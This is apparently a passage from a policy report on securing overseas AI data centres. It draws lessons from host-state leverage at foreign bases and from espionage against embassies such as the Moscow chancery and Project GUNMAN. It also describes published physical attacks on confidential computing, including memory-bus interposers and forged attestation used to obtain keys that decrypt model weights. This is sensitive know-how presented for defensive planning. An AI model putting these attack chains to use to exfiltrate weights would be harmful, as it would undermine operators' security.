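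Erdogan gave a different reason in an interview published as CNN's *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, saying that Turkey had cut the power at all its bases to stop aircraft the plotters controlled from taking off. This was a real danger at Incirlik, since tankers from the base had refuelled the plotters' F-16s, according to Turkish officials. Police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and several others there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016).

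Internal security is the more convincing explanation for the original cut. Erdogan discussed Gulen and the power supply in the same interview without making one a condition of the other. Turkey also reopened the airspace after a day, although closing it hurt the American campaign much more than the blackout did. A government trying to force an extradition would have had good reason to keep it closed. The delay in restoring power is harder to explain. Turkish police were still making arrests on the base, so officials may have been cautious, or they may have been content to let Washington worry. The United States never handed over Gulen, who died in Pennsylvania in 2024. The cut clearly disrupted the base, but there is little evidence that Turkey used it to coerce the United States.

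Before his arrest, Van asked the Americans for asylum, and they refused. The host at Incirlik was therefore at least two groups, a government and some of its officers, and the Americans lost electricity because the two were fighting each other. Similarly, if Abu Dhabi puts air-defence troops inside the outer perimeter of an AI campus and the government comes to distrust them, it might seal the gates or cut power to the whole area, even if it has no quarrel with the operator. Good relations with the landlord wouldn't prevent this, and might make the government more suspicious.

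### Disputes without a reported utility cut

Guantanamo and Incirlik are well known because the host cut a utility. A search for such cuts misses disputes in which the host left the utilities on, so relying on these two cases would exaggerate how often hosts use this leverage. Two disputes from 2026 help correct that bias.

In May 2026 the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, without first consulting Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials feared it would restart the war with Iran and refused to let American forces use the kingdom's airspace for it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman maintained the refusal in several calls with President Trump, and the operation ended within 48 hours, according to Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. New Lines Magazine reports that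 Kuwait also refused the use of its bases.

The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, adds that the White House threatened to withhold missile interceptors and that Riyadh then backed down. The two accounts are compatible if Saudi Arabia restored access after the operation ended, though neither gives that sequence. American officials were also considering moving some forces out of Saudi Arabia.

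Spain refused to let the United States use its bases or airspace for the war with Iran. In July Trump said he had ordered a cutoff of American trade with Spain, according to CNA's *Trump says at NATO summit he has ordered cutoff of US trade* (2026). None of these reports mentions a cut to water or power at the bases. A minor interruption could have gone unreported, but a blackout at a major American base during a war would have been hard to conceal.

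Withholding permission was a better option for these hosts than cutting power, because it could stop the operation they objected to without affecting the rest of the base. The US military needs access, basing and overflight permissions, and in some cases has no alternative route if a country refuses them, according to bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases*. Saudi Arabia ended an operation in two days by withholding permission, whereas six days without commercial power barely slowed the campaign from Incirlik.

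Cutting a data hall's fibre is the nearest equivalent to closing the airspace, because the machines can still run but their output can't leave the country. A host with a narrower objection could order the operator to stop serving one customer, such as a foreign military, and might well do so before cutting off the power.

The cases here include two utility cuts in seven disputes, counting the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis separately and including Kuwait. This is not an estimate of how often hosts cut utilities, because the cases are not a random sample, two of them concern the same operation, and disputes settled in private are missing. The cases do show that a host can leave the utilities on during a serious dispute with Washington, and that the same host can act differently two years later.

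### How far an AI site resembles a base

A gigawatt cluster needs far more energy than a base. The two generators installed at Guantanamo after the water crisis could produce 15 megawatts between them, about one sixty-seventh of a gigawatt. The aircraft that flew fuel to Incirlik carried about 21,000 litres. Burned in diesel generators at the earlier rate of 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, this would produce

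21,000 ÷ 0.25 = 84,000 kilowatt-hours

which would run a gigawatt site for about five minutes. Keeping the site going entirely by air would take nearly 290 flights a day. Airlift can supply a base for a while, but for a large AI site it could bring in only spare parts and staff.

The supply routes differ too. Guantanamo has a harbour, and Cuba couldn't stop American ships from reaching it without attacking them. Incirlik is inland, so the transport aircraft had to cross Turkish airspace, which Turkey had closed on the first day and could have closed again. An AI campus in Abu Dhabi would be more like Incirlik, but its operator would have no military to fly in fuel and engineers at short notice. The operator's replacement staff would need visas, and its cargo would have to clear customs.

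Soldiers also give a base some protection from the host. Turkish police drove onto Incirlik to make arrests, but they never questioned American personnel or searched American facilities, Sisk reports. Cuba would have had to fight to take Guantanamo. Few governments would expect the United States to send Marines to secure the water supply of an OpenAI data hall, although an administration that considered the site vital might put pressure on the host in other ways.

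Software is easier to move than aircraft, which gives an AI operator an advantage that a base may lack. The coalition needed extra tanker aircraft to reach northern Syria from more distant bases. A company with spare chips elsewhere can redirect users' requests over the internet, unless the data has to stay in the country.

Cuba also had less reason for restraint than a Gulf host would. The United States already had an economic embargo against Cuba, so Castro had little American business left to lose, and he disputed the legality of the base. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, carrying out the threat did him little lasting damage. A Gulf state that has invited an AI company and is still waiting for chips has much more to lose, so Cuba's conduct is a poor guide to how likely a Gulf host is to cut the power. If one did, though, the effects would probably be worse than at either base.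 People at Incirlik could sleep beside an air conditioner during the six days without power, but chips that lose their cooling have to slow down or stop within minutes.

### Self-sufficiency as a remedy

Once Guantanamo's desalination plant was complete, Cuba could no longer threaten the base's water supply. The plant still needed fuel, but the Navy could bring it by sea. The base was self-sufficient in the sense that whatever it still needed from outside could arrive by a route Cuba didn't control.

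An AI site could not easily meet this condition, since its gas would come through the host's pipelines and its diesel over the host's roads. Even if the site were on the coast and had its own fuel terminal, its supply ships would have to cross the host's territorial waters. A nuclear reactor comes closer, because it can run for a year or more between refuellings, but it would take years to build and need a licence from the host's nuclear regulator.

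Supplying a small part of the site independently is more realistic. Power Magazine's article on Incirlik made this case for bases in 2016, arguing that renewable sources for critical loads would let a base hold out longer than one that relied on fuel deliveries, though cost and immature technology were obstacles at the time. Scaled down to 20 megawatts, the steady gigawatt of solar power that Masdar and EWEC are planning becomes

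- 5,200 × 0.02 = 104 megawatts of solar panels
- 19,000 × 0.02 = 380 megawatt-hours of batteries.

At 1 to 2 hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 1 to 2 square kilometres; the Abu Dhabi campus covers about 26. After cooling and losses, 20 megawatts would run about 120 of the 72-chip racks described earlier. That is a small fraction of a gigawatt site, but it could keep some essential customers online and give the operator time to copy data abroad and erase its keys in an orderly way. The host could still cut the fibre or enter by force.

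The operator would have to build all this before any dispute. According to *The 1964 Water Crisis*, the Navy had recognised for years that Guantanamo needed its own water supply, but nobody treated it as urgent while Cuba was providing the water. After Cuba cut the supply, the base could wait nearly six months for its first desalinated water because tankers brought water in the meantime. A gigawatt site has no equivalent of those tankers. Cheap and reliable power from the host would also make an independent supply look like a waste of money until the operator needed it.

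Replacing the host's workers is a more doubtful part of the Guantanamo remedy. An operator that brought in its own technicians would be less exposed to a walkout and would give fewer people close to the host access to the building. But local jobs and contracts give the host a reason to keep the site running. Cuba lost most of the wages from the base when Johnson ordered the dismissals, so it then had less to lose from another confrontation. This mattered little at Guantanamo because the base no longer needed Cuban water. At an AI site that still depended on the host's grid, the operator would do better to keep the local workforce and train enough of its own staff to run the critical equipment in an emergency.

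## Historical cases: covert access through construction, freight and maintenance

Hosts have also gained secret access to American premises. The best-documented cases come from Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s, where Soviet builders hid listening devices in the structure of a new US embassy and Soviet intelligence put transmitters in typewriters at the old one. The typewriters leaked information for about eight years before the Americans found out, whereas people at a base notice a utility cut within minutes.

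### The Moscow chancery

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1969 to exchange sites for new embassies, and in 1972 they agreed on how to build them. The United States accepted Soviet labour and materials for its site in Moscow. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Representative Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, lists three reasons the State Department had for accepting: using American workers in Moscow would have entitled the Soviets to bring their own workers to Washington, Soviet workers might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in the city.

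The State Department was also under pressure to finish a deal. In an oral history published by ADST, a diplomatic history association, Arthur Hartman, US ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987, recalled that the department's negotiator objected to letting the Soviets prefabricate parts of the building off site. National security adviser Henry Kissinger ordered the department to sign anyway, because Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement ready for a summit.

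Work on the US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), Soviet plants cast the concrete components of the main office building, the chancery, without American supervision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* (1989) adds that US officials had believed a Soviet claim that local building practice didn't permit pouring concrete on site.

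At their own new embassy in Washington, the Soviets allowed only concrete poured on site. They inspected all materials before use and often stopped work when they had questions. About 30 Soviet staff oversaw an average of 100 American workers a day. In Moscow, 20 to 30 Seabees, from the US Navy's construction force, watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers. At the midpoints of those ranges, there was one American for every 28 workers, compared with one Soviet for every three or four in Washington. The American blueprints also named almost every office, so the Soviet builders knew where the sensitive rooms would be.

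US officials had known since 1979 that the new embassy building in Moscow was being bugged, Assistant Secretary of State Robert Lamb told Congress, according to The Press' *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* (1987). In 1980 Victor Sheymov, a KGB defector, repeatedly urged the United States to stop work, warning that the KGB would put devices in the precast concrete and steel beams and would tunnel to the foundations to add more later. US intelligence obtained independent confirmation in 1982, but construction continued for three more years. The Americans locked out the Soviet workers in August 1985, when the building was about 65% complete, according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

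The State Department had expected the whole complex, including housing, to cost $75 million to $100 million, but Congress had appropriated $192 million by 1987, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987). About $23 million had gone into the chancery.

### Why the plan to find the devices later failed

The Americans kept building because they expected to find and disable whatever the Soviets had planted. "We had a strategy for finding it," Lamb told Congress. But they didn't anticipate that the Soviets would use the structure itself as part of the listening system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes steel reinforcing rods that the builders had altered to serve as transmitters. Reinforced concrete is full of steel, so a metal detector is little help in finding an altered rod. The builders had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete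 to confuse scanners. Hartman recalled that a couple of suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packets.

*Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990) reported that by 1990 engineers feared the searches for devices were weakening the building. The searchers also couldn't tell when they had finished, and Hyde pointed out that a spy agency might let its target find a few devices to create a false sense of security.

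In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave US ambassador Robert Strauss some of the instruments from the bugging system and what he described as its plans. This admission by the host is strong public evidence that the bugging happened, since American agencies kept the technical details classified. It couldn't prove that the KGB had disclosed every bug in the building, and Strauss replied that people would suspect it of keeping a quarter of them back.

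The State Department proposed to demolish the chancery down to its foundation and basement and rebuild it for $270 million, most of it for security. Congress balked at the cost. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let the United States finish the building with a largely American workforce and American materials. Contractors, who needed top secret clearances, took the eight-storey building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed US guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in May 2000, nearly 15 years after the lockout, at a total cost of more than $370 million. Its lower floors house public and low-security work, so the United States never had to prove that those floors were free of bugs.

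The Soviets probably learned little from the devices, because the Americans never moved into the original building. But the devices still kept the United States out of its new offices for more than a decade. An AI operator could similarly lose the use of a data hall if it found one suspicious part and no longer trusted the rest.

### Project GUNMAN

In 1983 the US National Security Agency (NSA) learned that an ally had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history distributed by the agency, NSA analysts reasoned that if the Soviets would go to such lengths against an ally, the United States must be a high-priority target. In February 1984 President Ronald Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States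 (Maneki, 2012).

The replacements had to reach Moscow without Soviet interference. NSA staff first x-rayed each item and took it apart to have a record for later comparison. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could replicate. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door. The crates travelled as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs officers could not inspect, and even the staples in their burlap wrapping had microscopic markings. About ten tons of equipment went in. After the first day the Soviets turned off the power to the embassy's lift, officially for maintenance, so staff had to carry most of it up and down the stairs.

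On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and x-rayed the whole machine. Investigators eventually found implants in 16 typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three at the US consulate in Leningrad. The first had gone to Moscow in October 1976. The last four arrived in January 1984, five months after the NSA learned of the ally's discovery.

A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball covered in characters, and small metal arms control how far the ball turns and tilts. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with ones that had strong magnets in their tips. Sensors inside a metal bar detected how the magnets moved with each keystroke. The implant compressed each keystroke into four bits, stored up to eight keystrokes, and sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, fewer than the characters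 on the ball, so the listeners probably had to infer some letters from context.

Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs had custody of the typewriters, before they reached the embassy or consulate. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the job in half an hour. Investigators couldn't confirm this account. The FBI failed to trace where the typewriters had been and who had used them, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

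The Americans had come close to finding the implants in 1978, when inspectors discovered an unexplained antenna in the embassy's chimney. A technician x-rayed the power components of some typewriters but found nothing, because most of the implants then ran on batteries. Much of the inspectors' radio equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't detect the implants' short bursts. The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely while inspectors were in the area. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no device is present, unless the searchers know what kind of device to look for.

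### The African Union headquarters

China paid for and built the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed African Union sources, alleged that someone had copied data from the building's computers to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to the South China Morning Post, Le Monde also reported that the organisation had replaced its servers and that a search had found microphones in desks and walls. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) reports that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had supplied most of the computer systems and that the Chinese government had paid for them.

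China's ambassador to the African Union, Kuang Weilin, called the report "absurd", Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. He also questioned its intention and said it would create problems for China-Africa relations, according to Africanews' *China rubbishes claims it bugged African Union HQ* (2018).

Le Monde's allegation is much weaker evidence than the Moscow cases, where the victim examined the devices and published an account of at least some of them. A cautious organisation might replace its servers on suspicion alone, and traffic to Shanghai wouldn't by itself show who had arranged it. But if Le Monde was right, this case resembles an AI site more than the other two do, because the data came straight from the computers and left over a network.

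### The same opportunities at a data hall

A data hall gives the host's side similar opportunities, and some of them recur for as long as the site operates.

| Moment | What someone could do | Closest case | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring the shell | Hide sensors, antennas or cable routes | Moscow chancery | Watch the casting as well as the site |
| Installing switchgear and cooling controls | Add a hidden way to monitor or stop the plant | None of these | Inspect controllers and keep them off the server network |
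| Customs clearance of servers | Add or swap a part | GUNMAN | Seals, escorts and reference x-rays |
| Repairs by local contractors | Reach the racks with a good excuse | None of these | Escort every visitor and check the parts |
| Disposal of failed parts | Recover data from drives or boards | None of these | Destroy them inside the hall |

A data hall would need repairs far more often than an embassy. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day at the rate Meta saw while training Llama 3. Not every interruption needs a technician, but the operator would still have to track a steady flow of people and parts.

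Shah and Feldman argue that shared buildings add to the danger, because a rival's rack may be only inches away. More than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies, though these sites hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who the other tenants are. Shah and Feldman want companies with advanced AI systems to find out who their neighbours are, and suggest standards for entry, staff screening and hardware vetting. They acknowledge that US regulators have few ways to enforce such standards abroad. An operator that rents a whole building has no neighbours inside it, but still has to deal with the landlord's contractors.

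AI hardware has a shorter life than an embassy. If an operator replaces its servers every four years, any implants in them are removed too. But each replacement brings a new shipment through customs, and the Soviets used new shipments to install improved implants in 1982 and 1984. Devices in the walls or the electrical plant could remain for decades.

A microphone in a wall can't copy model weights. Even a device inside a server would need some way to send out a very large amount of data. A typist working at five characters a second would give a GUNMAN implant about 20 bits a second to transmit. At that rate, one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would take

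8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 400,000,000,000 seconds

or about 12,700 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 13 seconds. A small implant would therefore be much more useful for stealing a key, if it could reach one, than for stealing the model itself. The thief would also need an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a discarded drive, which makes the disposal of failed parts more important than it looks.

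A network connection is much faster. At 100 megabits a second, sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours, or 11 nights at two hours a night. An operator can make such a transfer harder by limiting how much data each machine may send out of the hall.

### Rules for building securely abroad

In 1987 Congress required the State Department to certify the security of new buildings abroad intended for classified work before construction started. The State Department's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002) requires each project to have a security plan that covers its labour and procurement. Inspectors visit at the beginning and the end, and also midway when possible, to catch problems early. This addresses the mistake made in Moscow, where serious inspection began only after the structure was in place.

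The State Department's *Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994) treats materials as secure only while cleared US citizens or approved technical devices control them continuously. If escorts lose sight of a shipment, the department considers it compromised. If nobody can inspect the materials in that shipment, builders may use them in the building, but not in its most sensitive areas.

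The U.S. Code's *Use of cleared personnel to ensure secure maintenance and repair* requires the Secretary of State to make rules for using people with security clearances in maintenance and repair. The State Department also employs construction surveillance technicians. A job notice, Cape Fox Shared Services' *Construction Surveillance Technician (DOS CONUS)* (2026), says they keep unauthorised materials off the site and watch workers to prevent them from planting devices.

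Security clearances don't eliminate insider risk. In December 1986 Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy, confessed to helping the KGB obtain classified material. The embassy's alarms had depended on one guard's attention. Claims that Marines let Soviet agents roam the building were less certain, and Time's *Fallout from the Scandal* reported that two of the accused had apparently repudiated or contradicted key parts of their statements. The State Department still replaced five communications centres that might have been compromised, at $5 million each. An operator should therefore not let any one employee, American or local, both open the inner door and switch off the alarm.

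### Whether the rules could work for a gigawatt campus

None of these rules covers a commercial data hall, but an operator could adopt them by contract. Suppose that a gigawatt campus has 5,000 builders on site at its peak. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, it would need

5,000 × 0.3 = 1,500 overseers

If each cost $300,000 a year, the total for a two-year project would be $900 million. This is 3% of the reported $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE and, by the earlier Carnegie-based estimate, about what a gigawatt site would lose from a two-month delay.

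Finding the people would probably be harder than paying them. A contractor's notice, *Construction Surveillance Technician Team Lead (CSTTL)*, requires technicians to have at least five years' experience in a relevant field, so the workforce can't grow quickly. The host would also have to admit 1,500 inspectors. In Moscow, the construction contract limited the State Department to nine supervisors on site, according to Hyde, and sometimes only five were there.

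Secure construction has also tended to run late. GAO's *State Department* (1991) found that more than half of the 57 projects in the department's secure building programme were over a year behind schedule, and that costs had risen by an average of 21%. The causes included poor estimates and difficulty acquiring sites, so security was not the only cause. But few companies in a hurry would accept a year's delay, which would cost a gigawatt site more than $5 billion.

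Applying the strict rules only where the servers are would be more realistic, much as the Americans secured only the upper floors in Moscow. If a tenth of the builders work in the data halls and network rooms, the operator would need 150 overseers at the same ratio. Ordinary inspectors could watch the rest of the campus, as long as the operator assumes that the host can monitor the outer walls, the power supply and the cooling plant.

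Escorting the servers also looks feasible. A gigawatt of computing takes about 7,000 racks at 140 kilowatts each. A rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so about seven of them weigh as much as all the equipment the NSA sent to Moscow. Delivering them all in a year would mean moving 27 tonnes a day, or one 100-tonne cargo flight every four days. A small team of couriers could accompany each flight.

Customs would be harder, because a company's servers don't travel as diplomatic cargo. The operator would need the host to agree that customs officers will open crates only while the operator's staff are watching. If G42 owns the chips, the operator would need this right over another company's freight.

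Inspecting a sample of the racks would do little against a careful thief, who needs to compromise only one. If the operator takes apart a random tenth of the racks and only one contains an implant, the operator has a 10% chance of finding it. Seals and light sensors are cheap enough to use on every crate, so the operator could save full inspections for crates that show signs of tampering. It could use a suspect rack to run an older model on a separate network with separate keys, just as the State Department lets builders use suspect materials outside the most sensitive rooms.

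The operator has to negotiate access to the building site before the contractors pour the concrete. It is probably too late to do this for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which were due by the end of 2026. The operator can still negotiate access for the later phases, and it can tighten its control of freight with each new generation of chips.

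## Laboratory attacks that need physical access

Controlling freight and visitors makes it harder for someone on the host's side to reach a server, but the operator must also consider what that person could take if they reached one. The best target is a running server, because its keys are in memory and the model weights are in use. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in running machines, but in 2025 two academic research groups defeated it with cheap homemade devices.

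### Where the weights are

The weights arrive as encrypted files on a disk or over the network. Once the server has the key, its main processor (CPU) decrypts them, holds them in main memory and passes them to the GPUs. Intel (2026) explains that its server processors can encrypt everything they send to main memory, while data inside the processor stays unencrypted. Confidential computing gives each protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer that may share the hardware with others) a memory key that the server's administrators can't read.

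Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with an Intel CPU and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are from the Blackwell generation. In confidential mode, this server also encrypts data and commands sent from the CPU to the GPUs, and traffic between GPUs. The paper describes the model weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, but every encrypted boundary it lists is a link between chips. In the previous generation, Hopper, Nvidia left GPU memory unencrypted and relied on the packaging to protect it, since the memory and processor are sealed in the same component.

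| Location of the weights | State in confidential mode | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Ordinary disk encryption | Little without the key |
| Main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Patterns in the encrypted data |
| Inside the CPU | Readable | Side channels |
| Link from CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Size and timing of transfers |
| GPU memory | Inside the GPU package | Possibly the weights, to anyone who could tap the package while it runs |
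| Links between GPUs | Encrypted | Size and timing of transfers |

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced inference performance by about 1% to 3% in well-configured systems. Poorly configured systems lost 30% to 40%, largely because each instruction from the CPU to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer and some software sends many small instructions. In a synthetic test, sending 181 instructions separately made each step take 2.4 times as long as without protection, but bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of performance because the chips constantly exchange encrypted results.

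On the earlier estimates for a gigawatt site, a 3% loss of inference would cost up to $2 million a day in sales, and a 13% loss of training would waste about $2.1 million of capital value. An operator could reasonably accept these losses to protect a leading model. But the study measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

### How the operator decides which machine gets the key

The operator can require attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. As the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the loaded software, and signs it with a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. The operator's key server, which can be in the United States, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. The GPU also supplies its own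 signed report. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key.

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that a chip will correctly report the measurement of a program with a backdoor, so the operator has to know which measurements to trust. Standard attestation also doesn't reveal where the machine is, so a server in Abu Dhabi and an identical one in a private garage can produce equally valid reports.

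### Two attacks on main memory

The first attack, TEE.fail, is named after the trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and lets an instrument record the passing signals. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. It works on DDR5, the type of memory module in recent servers.

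The interposer captures only encrypted data, but as long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer will see only two patterns there, and after learning which one means "yes" can read every later answer without decrypting anything. Creating digital signatures can leak the secret signing key in a similar way, because the processor repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and the signing key determines which ones. The researchers could work out that key by recognising the encrypted entries.

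On fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify a machine's attestations, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides even the ciphertext from a server's administrators, but it doesn't hide signals on the wires outside the chip. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the list of affected processors to the fourth generation and to Xeon 6, the family used in the Blackwell speed tests.

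The second attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed it with the University of Birmingham, reports that it works on both Intel and AMD servers. The device redirects memory requests, rather than only observing them, so that two addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then use an address they are allowed to access to reach protected data. Battering RAM works despite the software fixes that Intel and AMD introduced after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024. According to Intel, the attack on its processors was specific to third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory, so it is less of a threat to a new AI hall than TEE.fail.

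Researchers at KU Leuven name data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard, and warn that the attack can leave no trace. They were not writing about foreign hosts, but a host with a maintenance contract could have both routes.

### Why a stolen attestation key is so valuable

A stolen attestation key can expose more than a leaked password or customer record, because it lets an attacker sign false reports that an unprotected machine is protected. If the operator's key server accepts such a report, it will send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker can then decrypt the files on their own computer, without reading the weights out of another machine's memory.

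Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They forged an Intel attestation, borrowed a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer, and used the two to pass the checks of a real software package while running AI work without any protection. They did not have to break the Nvidia chip, because nothing tied its attestation firmly enough to the machine that presented it.

The attacker may not need to enter the data hall. If the key server accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, an attacker can buy a similar server, extract its attestation key in a private laboratory and use that key to impersonate a machine in the hall. The operator can prevent this by listing the individual processors it has installed and refusing all others. The attacker would then need the attestation key from a listed machine, which would require physical access to the hall or its freight.

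Attackers can also get such a key without physical access. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers combined several firmware flaws to obtain the secret behind attestation on AMD's first chips of this type. An operator should therefore not treat a valid attestation as sufficient proof, even in a well-guarded building.

### What the attacks did not show

Neither group read weights from the memory packaged with a GPU. That memory has no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to work inside the package without stopping the chip. A well-funded intelligence agency may be able to do this, but the 2025 results are not evidence that it can.

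The TEE.fail method also couldn't easily recover a model from encrypted main memory. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. If each weight takes one byte, a block can hold

256¹⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

different combinations, and the observer would need a separate dictionary for every address. Real weights aren't evenly distributed, but the number is still hopelessly large. The method works on keys because the table of possible entries is small.

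To use TEE.fail, an attacker needs a device on a memory module and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, control of the kernel, the core of the server's operating system. A cloud company's own staff might have this control, but a landlord's technician normally wouldn't. An intruder could restart a machine with different software, but the operator would see the machine go offline, and its keys would disappear from memory. The researchers also used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that would be hard to hide in a crowded rack. An intelligence service could probably make something smaller, as the Soviets did for the embassy typewriters.

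Many of the newest AI racks, such as Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks, use Nvidia's Arm-based Grace CPUs. Their main memory is soldered to the board, so an interposer made for a socket wouldn't fit. But these racks may also lack some of the protection that confidential computing provides on the CPU side. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) had to use an emulator to test a new attestation method on Arm's version of confidential computing, because no production hardware for it was available. An operator with Arm-based racks should check that the CPU side is protected at all before relying on the GPU side.

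### The chipmakers' replies

AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside the protection they promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations" for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report by researchers from the Battering RAM team. Intel's announcement does not change the company's position on physical attacks.

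Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that protected areas are supposed to address. The chipmakers had documented before the attacks that their protections don't cover physical access, but a customer told that a cloud provider can't see its data would reasonably assume that the provider's technicians can't either.

AMD has occasionally patched attacks it considers out of scope. In December 2025, it released firmware updates for another attack that requires physical access, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. A similar update can't fix TEE.fail, because the weakness is in the encryption hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a microcode fix for current CPUs.

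Some Intel processors have an integrity mode that stores a short check value with each piece of data to detect changes made in memory. This may help against devices that tamper with data, but not against those that only read it. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the ciphertext each time the processor wrote to memory, but covered no more than 512 megabytes. Server chips dropped this variation to protect as much as a terabyte. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026", and recent software proposals don't include one. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) excludes physical attacks from its security analysis and treats them as a reason to choose carefully where machines are hosted.

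### Who vouches for the building

If the chips can't resist physical attacks, a remote customer needs to know who can reach them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Data Center Execution Assurance. It links the processor's attestation to a second report from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how the server started. The company running the infrastructure certifies that component. A customer can then check that both reports come from the same machine, and that the machine belongs to a data centre the customer trusts. The researchers built a working version on Google Cloud.

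TEE Anchor is simpler. An organisation records the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. When a machine requests a key, the key server checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate from that organisation. Sakurai measured an extra delay of about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. If a machine goes missing, the organisation can cancel its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

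These systems can distinguish a server in a certified building from an identical one in a garage, but they don't prevent physical attacks inside the building. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", reasoning that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, whether through bad management or a compromised supply chain.

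A host state may be anything but disinterested in a leading AI model. Suppose that the stolen weights would be worth V to the host, that exposure would cost it R, and that the probability of exposure is d. Fear for its reputation deters the host only if

d × R > V

If the host sees a 5% chance of being caught, it will be deterred only if its loss from being caught is more than 20 times the gain from the attack. An attack that leaves no trace makes the chance of being caught small. A commercial landlord might still refuse to take part, since it would bear much of the loss while the state received most of the gain, but it might not be free to refuse an order from a security service.

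The standard trust assumptions are almost the opposite of what a divided site needs. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design is meant to protect against whoever administers the server, but relies on whoever physically hosts it not to attack the hardware. At an ordinary cloud site, one company usually does both. At a site like Stargate UAE, the American operator administers the machines and has most to fear from the people around the building. Confidential computing still protects the operator from hackers and dishonest administrators, and it can protect OpenAI's weights from Oracle's staff if Oracle runs the servers, but it offers less protection from the landlord.

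*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that confidential computing lets AI companies run closed models on "hardware they do not own" while keeping control of the weights. That holds against an owner who has only remote access. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and can demand to inspect them in person, that control depends on who watches the inspection.

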